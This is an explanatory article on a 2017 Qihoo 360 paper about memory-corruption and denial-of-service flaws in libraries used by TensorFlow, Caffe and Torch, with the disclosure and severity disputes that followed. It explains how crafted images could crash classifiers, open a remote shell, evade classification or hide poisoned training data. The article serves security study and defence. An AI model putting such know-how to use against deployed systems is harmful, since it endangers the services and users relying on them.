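# Qihoo 360's 2017 research on security flaws in deep learning frameworks

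## Deep learning software and its security before the paper

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017) is a short paper about programming errors in the software used to build and run neural networks. Its authors were Qixue Xiao and Deyue Zhang of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, Kang Li of the University of Georgia, and Weilin Xu of the University of Virginia. They examined three popular packages, TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, and reported 15 numbered vulnerabilities in software those packages depend on. Their stated aim was to raise awareness of these errors. Researchers were putting a great deal of work into fooling neural networks, and the four thought ordinary software bugs deserved some of that effort.

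Li came to the subject from bug hunting. *深度学习应用中的漏洞讲座* ("Lecture on vulnerabilities in deep learning applications"), Tencent Cloud's 2018 notice for a lecture at Tsinghua University, lists several hacking-contest teams that Li founded or mentored. One reached the final of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a US military research contest for machines that find and patch software flaws by themselves. Xu had worked on attacks against machine learning models, co-writing a 2016 paper on automatically evading classifiers.

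Qihoo 360, usually called 360, was a consumer software company with a large security research operation. It had 550 million monthly users and took in 12.24 billion yuan in 2017, according to Zhu's *360 reports net profit growth in 2017*. Fortune's *This Tech Mogul Got $12 Billion Richer Just By Relocating His Company* (2018) reported that most of its sales came from online advertising, much of it aimed at users of its antivirus products. The company delisted from New York in 2016 after a $9.3 billion buyout, and on 3 November 2017 it announced a return to the Chinese market through a listed elevator maker. Yang's *Security Specialist Qihoo Finds Safety in Backdoor Listing* (2017) put the deal at 50.4 billion yuan. The company's chairman, Zhou Hongyi, gave the "national interest" as an important reason for the move, according to Reuters' *Qihoo 360 chairman cites national interest in Shanghai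 backdoor listing* (2017). The paper came out the same month, probably by coincidence, since some of the flaws it described had been public since August. The company said on its 360 Total Security blog that it found 519 vulnerabilities that year. If that total includes the 15 in the paper, they made up less than 3 percent of it.

### Three layers of software

A deep learning framework is software that supplies ready-made parts for building, training and running neural networks. The developer designs the model and decides what the application does with the model's output. The framework handles matrix multiplication, reads input and runs computations on graphics chips.

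Xiao and colleagues describe a typical application as three layers. The top layer contains the application's own logic and the trained model. A model file is mostly data. *Checking Defects in Deep Learning AI Models*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, breaks it down into the model's layers, their parameters and their weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted. The framework is the middle layer. The bottom layer consists of dependencies, the separate packages that the framework needs to run. These include OpenCV, a computer vision library; NumPy, which does numerical work in Python; and protobuf, which handles the format in which some frameworks store their models.

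The order in which these software layers run matters for security. For example, a web service might use Caffe to name the object in a photograph. Caffe relies on libraries such as OpenCV to read image files. When a user uploads a BMP picture, OpenCV identifies the format from the first few bytes and starts its BMP decoder. The decoder reads the picture's width, height and colour palette from the header, allocates memory to match, and copies the pixels into a grid of numbers. The neural network runs only after this decoding. The program scales the grid to the size the network expects, and Caffe passes the numbers through the network's layers to compute a score for each category. The application then prints the category with the highest score.

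The decoder, in the bottom layer, is the first code to touch the file and the only code that has to handle it exactly as the sender made it. The code above it receives a regular grid. Security researchers call the places where attacker-controlled data can enter a system its attack surface, and here much of it is in code that the application's developer did not write. Xiao and colleagues point out that the lower two layers are often invisible to that developer.

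*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* measures each framework's size by its lines of code and the number of packages it depends on.

| Framework studied | Lines of code | Dependencies | What they counted as a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | more than 887,000 | 97 | Python modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | more than 127,000 | 137 | linked libraries |
| Torch7, with OpenCV added | more than 590,000 | 48 | Lua modules |

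The third column is not a reliable way to rank the frameworks, because the researchers used different counting methods. For Caffe, they used ldd, a Linux tool that lists every shared library a compiled program loads, including those that other libraries bring in. For TensorFlow and Torch, they counted the modules that the code imports. A single Python module can have several compiled libraries behind it and still count as one, so the difference in method may explain much of Caffe's lead.

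The authors also collected dependencies from the sample applications released with each framework, so the totals depend on the choice of samples. The packages they name for TensorFlow include librosa, an audio library that a photo-sorting program would not need. Standard Torch could open only a few image formats, so they studied a version with OpenCV added. This was reasonable because people did use that version, but the OpenCV flaws that the paper lists under Torch did not affect every Torch user. Even so, each framework brought dozens of other packages with it, and a flaw in any of those packages could affect applications built on the framework.

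### Flaws in code and weaknesses in models

An implementation flaw is an error in the program code. The attacks on AI that had drawn the most attention by 2017 do not need one. In the best-known case, researchers added faint, carefully calculated noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the network classifies the image as a gibbon. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. It works even when the software runs as its programmers intended, because it exploits a weakness in what the model has learned. In data poisoning, the attacker instead adds bad samples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

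Li later drew the same distinctions in a chart of threats to AI applications in *Reverse Engineering AI Models*, which had separate branches for implementation security, model security and data integrity. The distinction matters in practice because a programmer can usually fix a bug in a decoder with a few lines of code, protecting everyone who updates from that bug, whereas nobody can patch a model against adversarial examples in that way.

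Security research paid less attention to the code of deep learning systems than to other risks, and this continued for some time after the paper. The 2019 survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* found that most work still concentrated on leaks of private data and the correctness of classification, and it called for more auditing of the code. As late as 2024, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, by Lai, Chen and colleagues, presented its analysis of 3,049 vulnerabilities as the first systematic study of its kind.

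Implementation flaws differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. The mildest result is usually denial of service, where the program crashes, hangs or runs out of memory. An image file can cause this if its header declares an enormous width and the decoder tries to allocate memory for all those pixels.

Memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, is potentially much worse. For example, a decoder might reserve room for a palette of 256 colours and receive a file with 10,000. Unless the decoder checks the number, the extra colours overwrite whatever is stored next to the palette. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can sometimes make it run the attacker's own commands. When this works over a network, it is called remote code execution.

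Publicly known flaws generally get a CVE number, an identifier in a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities. One of the flaws 360 found is CVE-2017-12601. Its entry, CIRCL's *CVE-2017-12601 (GCVE-0-2017-12601)* (2017), describes a buffer overflow, a common form of memory corruption, in the function OpenCV uses to read the pixels of a BMP file. The entry has no severity score, and a CVE number does not indicate severity. Descriptions of the same flaw can also differ widely. The catalogue describes an older OpenCV flaw, CVE-2016-1516, as letting attackers execute arbitrary code, while Red Hat (2016), which distributes a version of Linux, described it as a way to crash applications and scored it 3.3 out of 10. Red Hat's score is based on the assumption that the attacker must trick someone into processing a malicious file, but a web service that classifies uploads will process the file without any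 trickery.

Researchers often look for such flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed or random inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer might take a valid photograph, flip a few bits, pass the result to the decoder, and repeat this millions of times, keeping every file that causes a crash. The better tools also track which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new parts. Xiao and colleagues found their flaws mainly by fuzzing, but noticed that it suits neural networks less well than file decoders. Decoders branch constantly, while a neural network puts nearly every image through the same sequence of calculations, so a tool that looks for new paths gets almost no guidance.

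### The closest earlier work

A group at the University of Maryland had already found a partial way around that limit. In *Summoning Demons*, released in January 2017, Stevens, Hong and colleagues examined whether an attacker could use bugs in machine learning software to corrupt its answers. They had in mind an attacker who wants a wrong result that nobody notices more than control of the machine. Suciu had presented the same work in a 2016 workshop talk.

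Fuzzers detect crashes, so they miss wrong answers that don't cause one. The group's method, steered fuzzing, makes the program crash when it gives a wrong answer. In the OpenCV experiment, they began with a photograph that the software correctly recognised as containing a face. They first wrapped the file-reading code so that any crash there would look like a normal exit, which kept the fuzzer from collecting ordinary decoder bugs. Then, just after the face-detection step, they inserted a few lines that crash the program if it has found no face. An unmodified fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, was then in effect searching for altered pictures in which the software no longer found a face.

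It took 10.1 million variations to produce a picture that worked. Google Photos displayed it properly and a person could see the face, but OpenCV rendered the file wrongly and so detected nothing. The trick worked in five trials out of five. This is evasion, which means making a classifier give the wrong answer for an input the attacker chose. An adversarial example produces the same result, but here the attacker needs to know nothing about the model, because OpenCV renders the picture wrongly before the model receives it.

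The group's second target was Malheur, a program that sorts reports on malicious software into families. Malheur opens compressed files with the general-purpose library libarchive, and a corrupted archive could make Malheur overwrite its own table of measurements. One bad file could therefore change how the program grouped other people's samples, which an adversarial example cannot do. The demonstration was somewhat artificial, since the group had switched off a standard defence that randomises memory addresses.

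Stevens, Suciu and colleagues found seven bugs in all: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in libarchive and one in the Python library Scikit-learn. They could exploit all but one. They disclosed five vulnerabilities to the maintainers and obtained three new CVE numbers, two for OpenCV and one for libarchive, which is not machine learning software. Bugs whose only effect was a wrong answer got no CVE number, and maintainers marked many of them "WONTFIX". According to the slides for the talk, the researchers reported one code execution flaw and were told that security was "not among our top priorities".

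The 360 researchers were rather dismissive of this work. They granted that the Maryland group had a similar goal but wrote that it "did not find or release vulnerabilities that are confirmed by OpenCV developers", whereas developers had confirmed the 360 researchers' findings. As evidence, they cited the discussion of the earlier reports on OpenCV's public issue tracker as of 3 September 2017.

Stevens and colleagues, however, report that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities by 27 January 2016 and intended to address them in future releases. The flaws were still there when the paper came out a year later.

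Both accounts can be true if acknowledging a report didn't mean tracking down the fault, and some evidence suggests that it didn't. On 13 August 2017 Bonaccorso complained in *Bug#872043*, a report filed with the Debian Linux project, that the people who had reported the OpenCV flaws were not helping its developers identify them and had not answered several reminders. Ten days later Red Hat closed its own record of one of the flaws, *CVE-2016-1516 opencv* (Mariš, 2017), without planning a fix. Anyone who consulted the tracker that September could fairly have concluded that the reports had stalled.

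The phrase "did not find" is harder to defend. GitHub (2021) lists the second of the Maryland group's OpenCV flaws, CVE-2016-1517, as fixed in version 3.3.1, and GitLab's *CVE-2016-1516* (2021) links the first to the same change in OpenCV's code. Debian LTS's security update *DLA-1438-1* covers CVE-2016-1516 together with eight of the OpenCV flaws that 360 reported. These entries do not prove that anyone traced the original crashes to their cause, but they show that maintainers treated the flaws as real. The 360 paper's remark also concerns only OpenCV. The maintainers of Malheur and libarchive had patched the flaws that the Maryland group found in their programs by May 2016, well over a year before the 360 paper appeared.

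## What the 2017 paper found and demonstrated

### Where an attacker can supply data

Xiao and colleagues examined how someone might attack a deep learning application, using the example of a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. Such programs usually learn from MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. An attacker could tamper with the image the program classifies, the images it learns from, or the trained model.

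Malformed input is the most direct route of attack, because the sender of a file controls every byte of it. A program that takes pictures only from its own camera is less exposed, because a person in front of the lens can choose what the camera sees but not how the data reaches the decoder. The researchers thought such a program could still be attacked. An attacker might compromise the sensor or, if the camera sends its pictures to a server for classification, could work out the protocol and send malformed data straight to the server. The researchers argued both points in one paragraph and reported no test of either.

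An attacker can poison training data without a software flaw, but a flaw can help hide the poisoning. The authors noticed that a framework and an ordinary image viewer may read the same file differently. For example, the viewer might display a file labeled 7 as a clear 7, while the framework decodes it as something else. Someone checking the training set by eye would accept the file, and the model would learn from an image that person never saw. The paper includes no example file and does not report how often the two readings differed. The idea is still credible because Stevens and colleagues had already made a photograph that Google Photos displayed properly and OpenCV did not.

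Models are a risk because many developers download a trained one instead of training their own. A doctored model can give wrong answers even if the software has no bugs. According to the paper, a bug in the code that reads model files would make the threat more realistic by helping the attacker disguise the doctoring.

For lack of space, the authors followed up only on malformed inputs that arrive in files or over a network. None of the flaws they list is in code that reads model files, so they only reason about attacks through models, as they do with training data, and don't demonstrate one.

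### The 15 entries

The table below groups the paper's 15 CVE entries by package. The third column shows the threat Xiao and colleagues assigned to each flaw, and the last summarises the flaw's public description. The descriptions of eight OpenCV flaws come from *Bug#872044* (Bonaccorso, 2017), another report to the Debian project. Most of the others come from OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities. The heap is the memory a program reserves while it runs, and a heap overflow is a write past the end of a reserved block.

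| Package | CVE number | Threat in the paper | Public description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (computer vision) | CVE-2017-12597 | heap overflow | out-of-bounds write |
| | CVE-2017-12598 | crash | out-of-bounds read |
| | CVE-2017-12599 | crash | out-of-bounds read |
| | CVE-2017-12600 | denial of service | uses up the processor |
| | CVE-2017-12601 | crash | buffer overflow |
| | CVE-2017-12602 | denial of service | uses up memory |
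| | CVE-2017-12603 | crash | invalid write |
| | CVE-2017-12604 | crash | out-of-bounds write |
| | CVE-2017-12605 | crash | out-of-bounds write |
| | CVE-2017-12606 | crash | out-of-bounds write |
| | CVE-2017-14136 | integer overflow | out-of-bounds write |
| NumPy (numerical work) | CVE-2017-12852 | denial of service | infinite loop |
| wave.py (WAV audio) | CVE-2017-14144 | denial of service | apparently none |
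| libjasper (JPEG 2000 images) | CVE-2017-9782 | heap overflow | out-of-bounds read |
| OpenEXR (EXR images) | CVE-2017-12596 | crash | out-of-bounds read |

All of these flaws are in dependencies, not in the code of TensorFlow, Caffe or Torch, although the abstract describes them as vulnerabilities "in popular deep learning frameworks". That wording is accurate only if a framework includes everything it needs to run. Arguably it does, since a malformed image can crash an application built on Caffe whichever package contains the bug. But Caffe's developers could not repair OpenCV's code, and the same flaws threatened photo software that had no neural network in it. The wave.py module comes with Python and is not a machine learning package.

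The paper lists 13 flaws under Caffe, 11 under Torch and only two under TensorFlow. All the Torch flaws come from OpenCV.

The 15 CVE numbers do not necessarily represent 15 independent mistakes. OSV's *CVE-2017-14136* (2017) attributes that flaw to an incomplete fix for CVE-2017-12597, in the same OpenCV function. Several other OpenCV entries concern neighbouring functions that copy pixels out of an image file, and some of these flaws may share a cause.

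The paper's threat labels are a poor guide to severity. Seven of the 11 OpenCV entries describe out-of-bounds writes, yet the paper labels five of those seven only as "crash". Conversely, it labels the libjasper flaw "heap overflow", whereas OSV's *CVE-2017-9782* (2017) describes an out-of-bounds read that crashes the program. The two OpenCV entries labeled as denial of service match their public descriptions. OSV's *CVE-2017-12600* (2017) describes a file that ties up the processor, and OSV's *CVE-2017-12602* (2017) describes one that exhausts memory.

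The CVE number for wave.py, CVE-2017-14144, does not appear to have a public record. It probably refers to a bug that zhangdeyue (2017), evidently the co-author Deyue Zhang, reported to Python's developers on 17 November. A WAV file with its channel count set to zero makes the module divide by zero. *CVE-2017-18207 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers this bug under a different number and marks it as disputed.

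Some of the entries are only loosely connected to deep learning. OSV's *CVE-2017-12596* (2017) describes the OpenEXR flaw as it occurs in exrmaketiled, a conversion tool supplied with OpenEXR. Caffe may well have been exposed to it too, but the paper includes no test of this. The paper describes three flaws in some detail, one for each kind of threat, and gives only a number and a label for the rest.

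### Denial of service: a loop that never ends

Most of the bugs the authors found lead to denial of service. Their example is a bug in NumPy's pad function, which makes an array longer. In "reflect" mode, pad fills the new places by mirroring the existing values. It does not repeat the end value, so for the array 1, 2, 3 it can mirror two values at each end, which gives 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

When the requested padding exceeds what the array can supply at once, NumPy's `pad` function works in rounds. It adds as much as the limit allows, recalculates the limit for the longer array, and repeats until the remaining amount is within the limit. The limit starts at one less than the array's length, which is −1 for an empty array. The remaining amount can never fall that low, so the loop never ends. OSV's *CVE-2017-12852* (2017) lists NumPy 1.13.1 and all earlier versions as affected.

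Shcherbina (2017), in *BUG*, fixed the flaw by adding a small check before the loop. If the array has no elements, pad stops with an error saying that there is nothing to reflect. The patch also added tests to confirm that padding an empty array by four places raises the error. This version, from 24 August, rejected every empty array. Three weeks later, Shcherbina (2017), in *Add a patch for the security vulnerability CVE-2017-12852 (rhbz#1483689)*, narrowed the check so that pad raises the error only when the caller asks for padding along an empty dimension.

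The researchers demonstrated this flaw on Urban Sound Classification, a sample TensorFlow application that sorts recordings of city noises. They used specially made sound files to make it hang, but do not describe the files, which presumably decoded to an empty array. A hang can be more of a nuisance than a crash because the process stays alive and keeps a processor busy, and a monitoring tool that only restarts crashed programs will not detect it. Still, the attacker gains nothing beyond the interruption, and the operator can limit the damage by setting a time limit on each file.

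### Evasion: a write in the wrong place

The paper proposes two ways an attacker could use memory corruption to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker could overwrite the result, or take over the order in which the program runs its instructions and make it skip or rearrange parts of the model.

The example is an out-of-bounds write in readData, the function OpenCV's BMP reader uses to copy pixels into the image grid. BMP files usually store the bottom row first, so the function starts at the last row of the grid and works upwards. To find that row, it multiplies the row length in bytes by one less than the number of rows, then adds the result to the grid's starting address.

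Older versions did this multiplication with 32-bit integers, which cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647. A colour picture 30,000 pixels wide needs 90,000 bytes a row, so 30,000 rows need 2.7 billion. The product then typically wraps round to a negative number, so the function starts writing at an address far before the grid, in memory that may belong to something else.

Alekhin (2017), in *CVE-2017-14136.patch*, changed the calculation to use a wider integer type. Another patch, which Xiao and colleagues reprint, makes OpenCV check before decoding that the width and height are above zero and that neither they nor the total number of pixels exceed fixed maximums. Xiao and colleagues do not match their example to a CVE number. It could be CVE-2017-12601, because Mariš (2017), in *CVE-2017-12601 opencv*, names the same function, or CVE-2017-14136, because Debian filed the patch that corrects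 the multiplication under that number.

The evidence for evasion is the weakest of the three. The authors write that such a flaw "can potentially overwrite classification results", but they report no case in which it did, whereas Stevens and colleagues had produced working evasions in OpenCV ten months earlier. They also do not address the fact that, in a program that decodes a picture and then classifies it, the decoder runs before the result exists. The network's real scores would replace anything written in their place beforehand. The attacker would have to overwrite something longer-lived, such as the model's weights, the list of category names or the result for an earlier picture, without crashing the program. That is not impossible, and an attacker with full control of the program could certainly change its answers.

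### System compromise: the palette overflow

The most serious flaw the paper reports is in how OpenCV reads the colour palette of a BMP picture. In a BMP with at most 8 bits per pixel, each pixel holds a number from 0 to 255 that refers to an entry in the palette, a table of colours near the start of the file. Each entry takes 4 bytes, so OpenCV set aside 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for any valid file.

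The file's header also contains the number of colours in the palette. The function readHeader multiplied that number by 4 and copied that many bytes into the buffer without checking that they would fit. If the number is 300, the function copies 1,200 bytes. The first 1,024 fill the buffer, and the other 176 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The sender of the file controls how many extra bytes are written and what they contain.

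A one-line bounds check prevents this. Before copying anything, the repaired function checks that the declared number is at most 256. If the number is 300, OpenCV abandons the file with an error. Alekhin's patch shows that an earlier version of the check required a number below 256, which blocked the attack but also rejected valid images that declared a full palette of 256 colours.

The mistake was probably very old. A copy of the BMP reader with an Intel copyright notice dated 2000 has the same unchecked palette read and the same multiplication for finding the last row. A few lines later, the old code handles a variant of the format with a shorter header. There it safely calculates the number of colours from the bits per pixel, ignoring any number the file might declare.

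Xiao and colleagues report that the flaw let them write to memory locations of their choice. They used a crafted image to force sample programs to open a remote shell, a command line that lets someone elsewhere on a network run commands on the machine. They name one program, cpp_classification, which Caffe's developers provide as an example of how to label a picture from C++ code.

This is strong evidence that a picture could do more than crash a deep learning application, but it leaves open how easily the attack would have worked on a service in use. The sample program is a command-line tool that opens a file on the same machine. The authors extend the result to cloud services that accept pictures over a network, which is reasonable because such a service could pass an uploaded picture to the same decoder. However, they do not state which operating system they used, whether its usual defences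 against memory corruption were switched on, or how often the attempt succeeded. Those details matter because randomised memory addresses can cause an attempted takeover to only crash the program.

The paper gives no CVE number for this flaw either. The closest public description is that of CVE-2017-12603, an invalid write in getBytes, the function that copies the palette. If they are the same flaw, the paper's table lists the flaw behind its most impressive demonstration as a "crash".

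### How much the search covered

The paper gives inconsistent totals for the flaws the authors found. The introduction puts the total at "multiple dozens", of which 15 received CVE numbers. A later section gives the total as "a dozen" and describes the 15 as a portion of them, which cannot be right. The larger figure is probably the intended one. The paper does not describe the flaws without CVE numbers, so readers cannot tell whether any of them were in the frameworks' own code.

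The authors do not say which fuzzing tool they used, how long it ran, how many inputs they tried or which packages they tested, so the table is hard to interpret. TensorFlow has two entries and Caffe has 13, which might mean that TensorFlow's dependencies had fewer flaws or that the authors spent most of their time on OpenCV.

Fuzzing was also more likely to find some kinds of flaw than others, since the better tools look for new paths through the code. The BMP reader's old source code has many such paths, with separate branches for two kinds of header, several pixel sizes from 1 to 32 bits, and compressed and uncompressed data.

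A digit classifier has hardly any branches that depend on the image. Suppose one of its layers divides by the image's total brightness, so that only an entirely black image causes a division by zero. An image with one grey pixel is very close to triggering the error, but it follows the same path through the code as a bright one, so the fuzzer would not keep it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, and random changes are unlikely to turn all of them black. Even if they did, the program might not crash, because dividing by zero in the floating-point arithmetic that neural networks use normally produces a special value such as infinity, and the calculation continues.

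Xiao and colleagues expected such tools to miss simple errors of this kind. A search that works well on file decoders but badly on model calculations will mostly find flaws in decoders, so the absence of TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch code from their table is weak evidence that the code was sound.

The researchers also considered logical errors, which do not corrupt memory. A program might, for example, use more of a file's data than it should during training or classification, perhaps because the framework parses the file slightly differently from desktop software. They thought this alone could be enough for an evasion. Such errors are hard to detect from the outside. When a model keeps misclassifying one group of inputs, the cause may be deliberate manipulation or too little training on inputs of that kind. The researchers had no method for telling these causes apart and left the problem for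 future work.

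## Disclosure, fixes and the dispute over severity

Most of the flaws in the paper were public months before it appeared. CIRCL dates the catalogue entry for one of the OpenCV flaws, CVE-2017-12601, to 7 August 2017. The entry cites report 9309 on OpenCV's public issue tracker and a public page of test files. Positive Technologies, a security vendor, gives 4 August in its database entry *PT-2017-4217* (2017), which credits "Xiaoqx" with finding the flaw, but no other record supports that date. The NumPy entry followed on 15 August. OSV links it to test files from BT123, the account that Deyue Zhang used on Python's bug tracker. The researchers presented their work at POC 2017, a security conference in Seoul. They posted the paper online on 29 November and published a version at the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops in 2018.

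The evidence suggests that the maintainers had no private warning, but this is not certain. Xiao and colleagues write that developers confirmed their findings and patched many of the flaws at their suggestion, but do not say how or when they first contacted them. A private email would leave no public trace. With plenty of notice, however, the maintainers would probably have had fixes ready, and they did not. On 13 August Bonaccorso was still waiting for fixes to the OpenCV flaws. NumPy's fix dates from 24 August, nine days after the catalogue entry. For at least six days, anyone could download files that triggered faults in OpenCV while users had no fix to install.

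This approach had some merit, because open-source projects take most bug reports in public and a test file lets a developer reproduce a fault at once. The Maryland group's OpenCV reports had stalled partly because the developers could not identify the flaws, whereas 360 gave its files names such as "4-buf-overflow-readData-memcpy", which indicate the function and the kind of fault. The paper also describes, but does not include, the picture that opened a remote shell.

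### How the fixes spread

OpenCV's developers needed two attempts at a fix. The first, pull request 9376 (a proposed code change), added the limits on image size. GitLab's *CVE-2017-12601* (2021) links the flaw of that number to this change. Alekhin wrote the second on 23 August to address CVE-2017-14136, a flaw left by an incomplete fix. He also corrected similar calculations in the readers for BMP, OpenEXR, JPEG, JPEG 2000, PAM and Sun raster images. The vulnerability database GCVE (2017) dates its entry for CVE-2017-14136 to 4 September, so this time the repair came before the announcement. For NumPy, OSV's *PYSEC-2017-1* (2017) lists 1.13.3 as the first repaired version.

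Releasing a fixed version of a library does not fix the copies people have already installed. Many Linux users get their libraries from a distribution such as Debian, which usually keeps the same version of each package for the life of a release so that updates do not break other programs. Its maintainers have to backport security fixes, which means copying them into the older code. For example, openSUSE's *CVE-2017-12852-pad-empty-array-infinite-loop.patch* adds the NumPy check to version 1.8.0, which came out in 2013.

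Some users got the OpenCV fixes years after others. The dates in the table come from LinuxSecurity's *Debian LTS* (2017), GCVE and Debian's *DLA-2799-1 opencv* (2021), and Gentoo's *OpenCV* (2017). Freexian's *CVE-2017-12601* shows which Debian release each update was for.

| Distribution | Date of OpenCV update | Time since 7 August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 7 | 29 September 2017 | under 2 months |
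| Gentoo | 14 December 2017 | 4 months |
| Debian 8 | 22 July 2018 | 11 months |
| Debian 9 | 30 October 2021 | 4 years and 2 months |

Debian 9 was the current stable release in August 2017, but it received its update last. All three Debian updates came from the long-term-support team, which maintains releases after their ordinary security support ends. That team already covered Debian 7 when the flaws became public, but did not take over Debian 9 until 2020. The regular security team probably did not think the flaws were urgent enough for a separate update. The 2021 update covers 18 flaws, including CVE-2016-1516 from the Maryland group, but omits the two 360 flaws that only tie up the processor or exhaust memory.

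Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-12601* (2017) lists the flaw as fixed in version 18.04 but ignored in 17.10 because support for that release had ended. Debian's *CVE-2017-12601* now shows the flaw as fixed in every release it lists.

Most of Gentoo's delay in dealing with the NumPy flaw came after a fix existed. Wagner (2017) opened *Bug 627952 (CVE-2017-12852)* little more than an hour after the catalogue entry appeared, and by 1 September a colleague had noted that NumPy's developers had a fix. Gentoo chose to move to a newer NumPy, which volunteers had to approve separately for each type of processor. They approved it for ordinary PCs in December 2018. One tester then held off approving it because 23 of NumPy's own tests failed and it was too hard to tell whether the new version had made anything worse. On 64-bit PowerPC machines, the new version failed 21 tests, compared with only two for the old,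 vulnerable version.

The last processor type passed in July 2019. Gentoo still could not delete the old version, because two scientific packages and the programs built on them depended on it. Gentoo eventually removed those packages, and the report closed in March 2020, 31 months after Wagner opened it.

Python users can also install OpenCV through the package opencv-python, which includes its own compiled copy of the library. Updating the Linux distribution does not change that copy. GitLab's advisory for the package dates from October 2021, so a developer who checked dependencies against that database may have had no warning for four years.

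### The wave.py dispute

Python's developers objected to calling one of 360's findings a vulnerability. The argument is on Python's public tracker, in zhangdeyue's *Improve exceptions in aifc, sunau and wave* (2017). On 17 November 2017, Zhang reported that the wave module divides by zero when a sound file declares no channels. Python then raises an exception, which ends the program unless the program contains code to catch it. Zhang attached a test file and proposed a fix the same day.

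No reply appeared for three months. On 1 March 2018 Zhang wrote that the bug was still in the latest test version of Python, and half an hour later passed on an email assigning it the number CVE-2017-18207. Serhiy Storchaka, one of Python's core developers, replied within hours, writing "I have no idea why this was classified as a vulnerability", and would not even have called it a bug. Storchaka argued that invalid files naturally cause exceptions and that the module was not meant to validate sound files, which would require reading the whole file and not just its header. Storchaka changed the report's category from "crash" to "enhancement".

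In a reply that also went to Python's mailing list, Zhang (posting as zhangdeyue) described the sound-classification project that had exposed the problem. The project loads its files with librosa, which passes them to the wave module, and neither checks them first. Zhang conceded that the bug was "easy and small" but thought Python should fix it, because many libraries used in speech recognition pass files on in this way.

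Ned Deily, another core developer, asked Zhang to have the CVE number withdrawn. When Zhang asked whether the number harmed Python, Deily said it did, because it implied a security problem that distributions and users would expect Python to fix. Deily wrote that a program that reads outside files must be ready for exceptions, and that if it stops because it failed to catch one, the program itself has a bug. Python's general rule, quoted in the tracker, is that a report counts as a security matter only if the attack gives the attacker a capability they did not already have.

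Storchaka had meanwhile written a patch that checks the channel count and makes the module report bad files with its own error type. At first Storchaka wanted to keep the change out of existing versions because it might break programs that open damaged files only to read the header. Further testing showed that opening such files had always failed. On 18 March Storchaka withdrew the objection and argued for including the patch in Python 3.7, and Deily agreed.

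Storchaka's reason for the change of mind partly supports Zhang. Code written to catch the wave module's own errors handles most damaged files, but it doesn't catch a division by zero, which is a different type of exception and stops the program. Storchaka acknowledged that such code could work in ordinary use and fail on a file made to attack it. If the module raised its own, clearer error instead, the program would catch it and keep running, contrary to Deily's earlier argument that a clearer error "would not change the end result for a program".

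Deily was right about the effect of the number, though. NVD marks the flaw as "disputed", but INCIBE's *CVE-2017-18207* (2018), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a score of 6.5 out of 10. Rapid7's *Huawei EulerOS* (2020) lists a Python security update for it, and NVD links to an openSUSE update from January 2020. Other distributions declined to act. The full note in Debian's *CVE-2017-18207* is "Nonsense report for Python", and Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-18207* (2018) marks the flaw as ignored.

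The 360 paper gives an unpublished number, CVE-2017-14144, for the wave.py bug. OpenCVE's *CVE-2017-14143* (2017) gives 5 September as the reservation date of the preceding number, so the paper's number probably dates from early September 2017, ten weeks before Zhang reported the bug to Python. zhangdeyue (2018), in *[issue32056] bug in Lib/wave.py* passed on the new number without mentioning the earlier one.

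The two numbers most likely refer to the same flaw. Both concern denial of service through the same small module, and the paper came out three months before CVE-2017-18207 existed, so it could not have used that number. But no document connects them, and there could be a second wave.py flaw that nobody published. Either way, 14 of the paper's 15 CVE numbers lead to a public entry. The paper's statement that the "corresponding developers" had confirmed its findings looks too broad. Python's developers had not yet replied on the tracker when the paper appeared, and they later rejected the claim that the flaw was a vulnerability.

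### Who has to check the file

OSV gives the NumPy flaw a severity score of 7.5, which counts as high, while Debian's security tracker rates it "unimportant" and adds "Negligible security impact". Debian's rating affected which packages got fixes. Freexian's page on the flaw still lists the NumPy packages in Debian 8 and 9 as vulnerable, although both releases received the OpenCV fixes. Gentoo likewise issued a security advisory for OpenCV but decided against one for NumPy.

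Much of the gap comes from what the score measures. A 7.5 here describes a flaw that an attacker can easily reach over a network, without an account or anyone's help, and that causes a complete loss of service but no theft or alteration of data. But `pad` is a function that programmers call, so an outsider can reach it only if an application turns a file into an empty array and then tries to pad it. Xiao and colleagues showed that a sample sound classifier could be made to hang this way, so such applications exist, but most programs that use NumPy are probably not among them. The score also depends on the version of the scale, and under the older one INCIBE lists the same flaw at 5.0, or medium.

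Nobody seriously disputed that the OpenCV flaws were security problems, but Linux distributions did not treat them as emergencies. Ubuntu lists a score of 8.8 in its entry for CVE-2017-12601 and warns that an attacker might be able to run code. Bonaccorso filed the Debian report as "important", but Debian 9 went four years without the fix. Gentoo described the flaws as remotely exploitable but gave its advisory a severity of only "normal".

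All three cases involve a disagreement about who must check untrusted files. The best argument for the library's developers is that only an application's developers know where its data comes from and how it should handle a bad file. A web service should reject the upload and carry on, while a researcher converting old recordings may prefer to stop. An exception leaves that choice to the caller. If every uncaught exception counted as a vulnerability in the library, the catalogue would fill with entries like CVE-2017-18207, and distribution maintainers would spend their limited time on them.

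The argument for fixing the wave module itself is that a great many programs use it. A developer writing a speech recogniser may call librosa without knowing that the wave module is involved, so it is unrealistic to expect every such developer to guard against the module's failures. A check inside the module takes a few lines and protects all of them, including those who will never read a security notice.

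The maintainers have the stronger argument about wave.py, because Python raises an exception that the caller can catch and recover from. This defence depends on how the library fails. OSV's *PYSEC-2017-75* (2017) describes a similar division by zero in aubio, an audio library whose file reader is written in C. In C, dividing an integer by zero usually crashes the whole process, so the caller has no exception to catch. NumPy's endless loop is also worse than an exception, because `pad` never returns to its caller. The caller could check for an empty array first, but only if its author knew that `pad` needed this.

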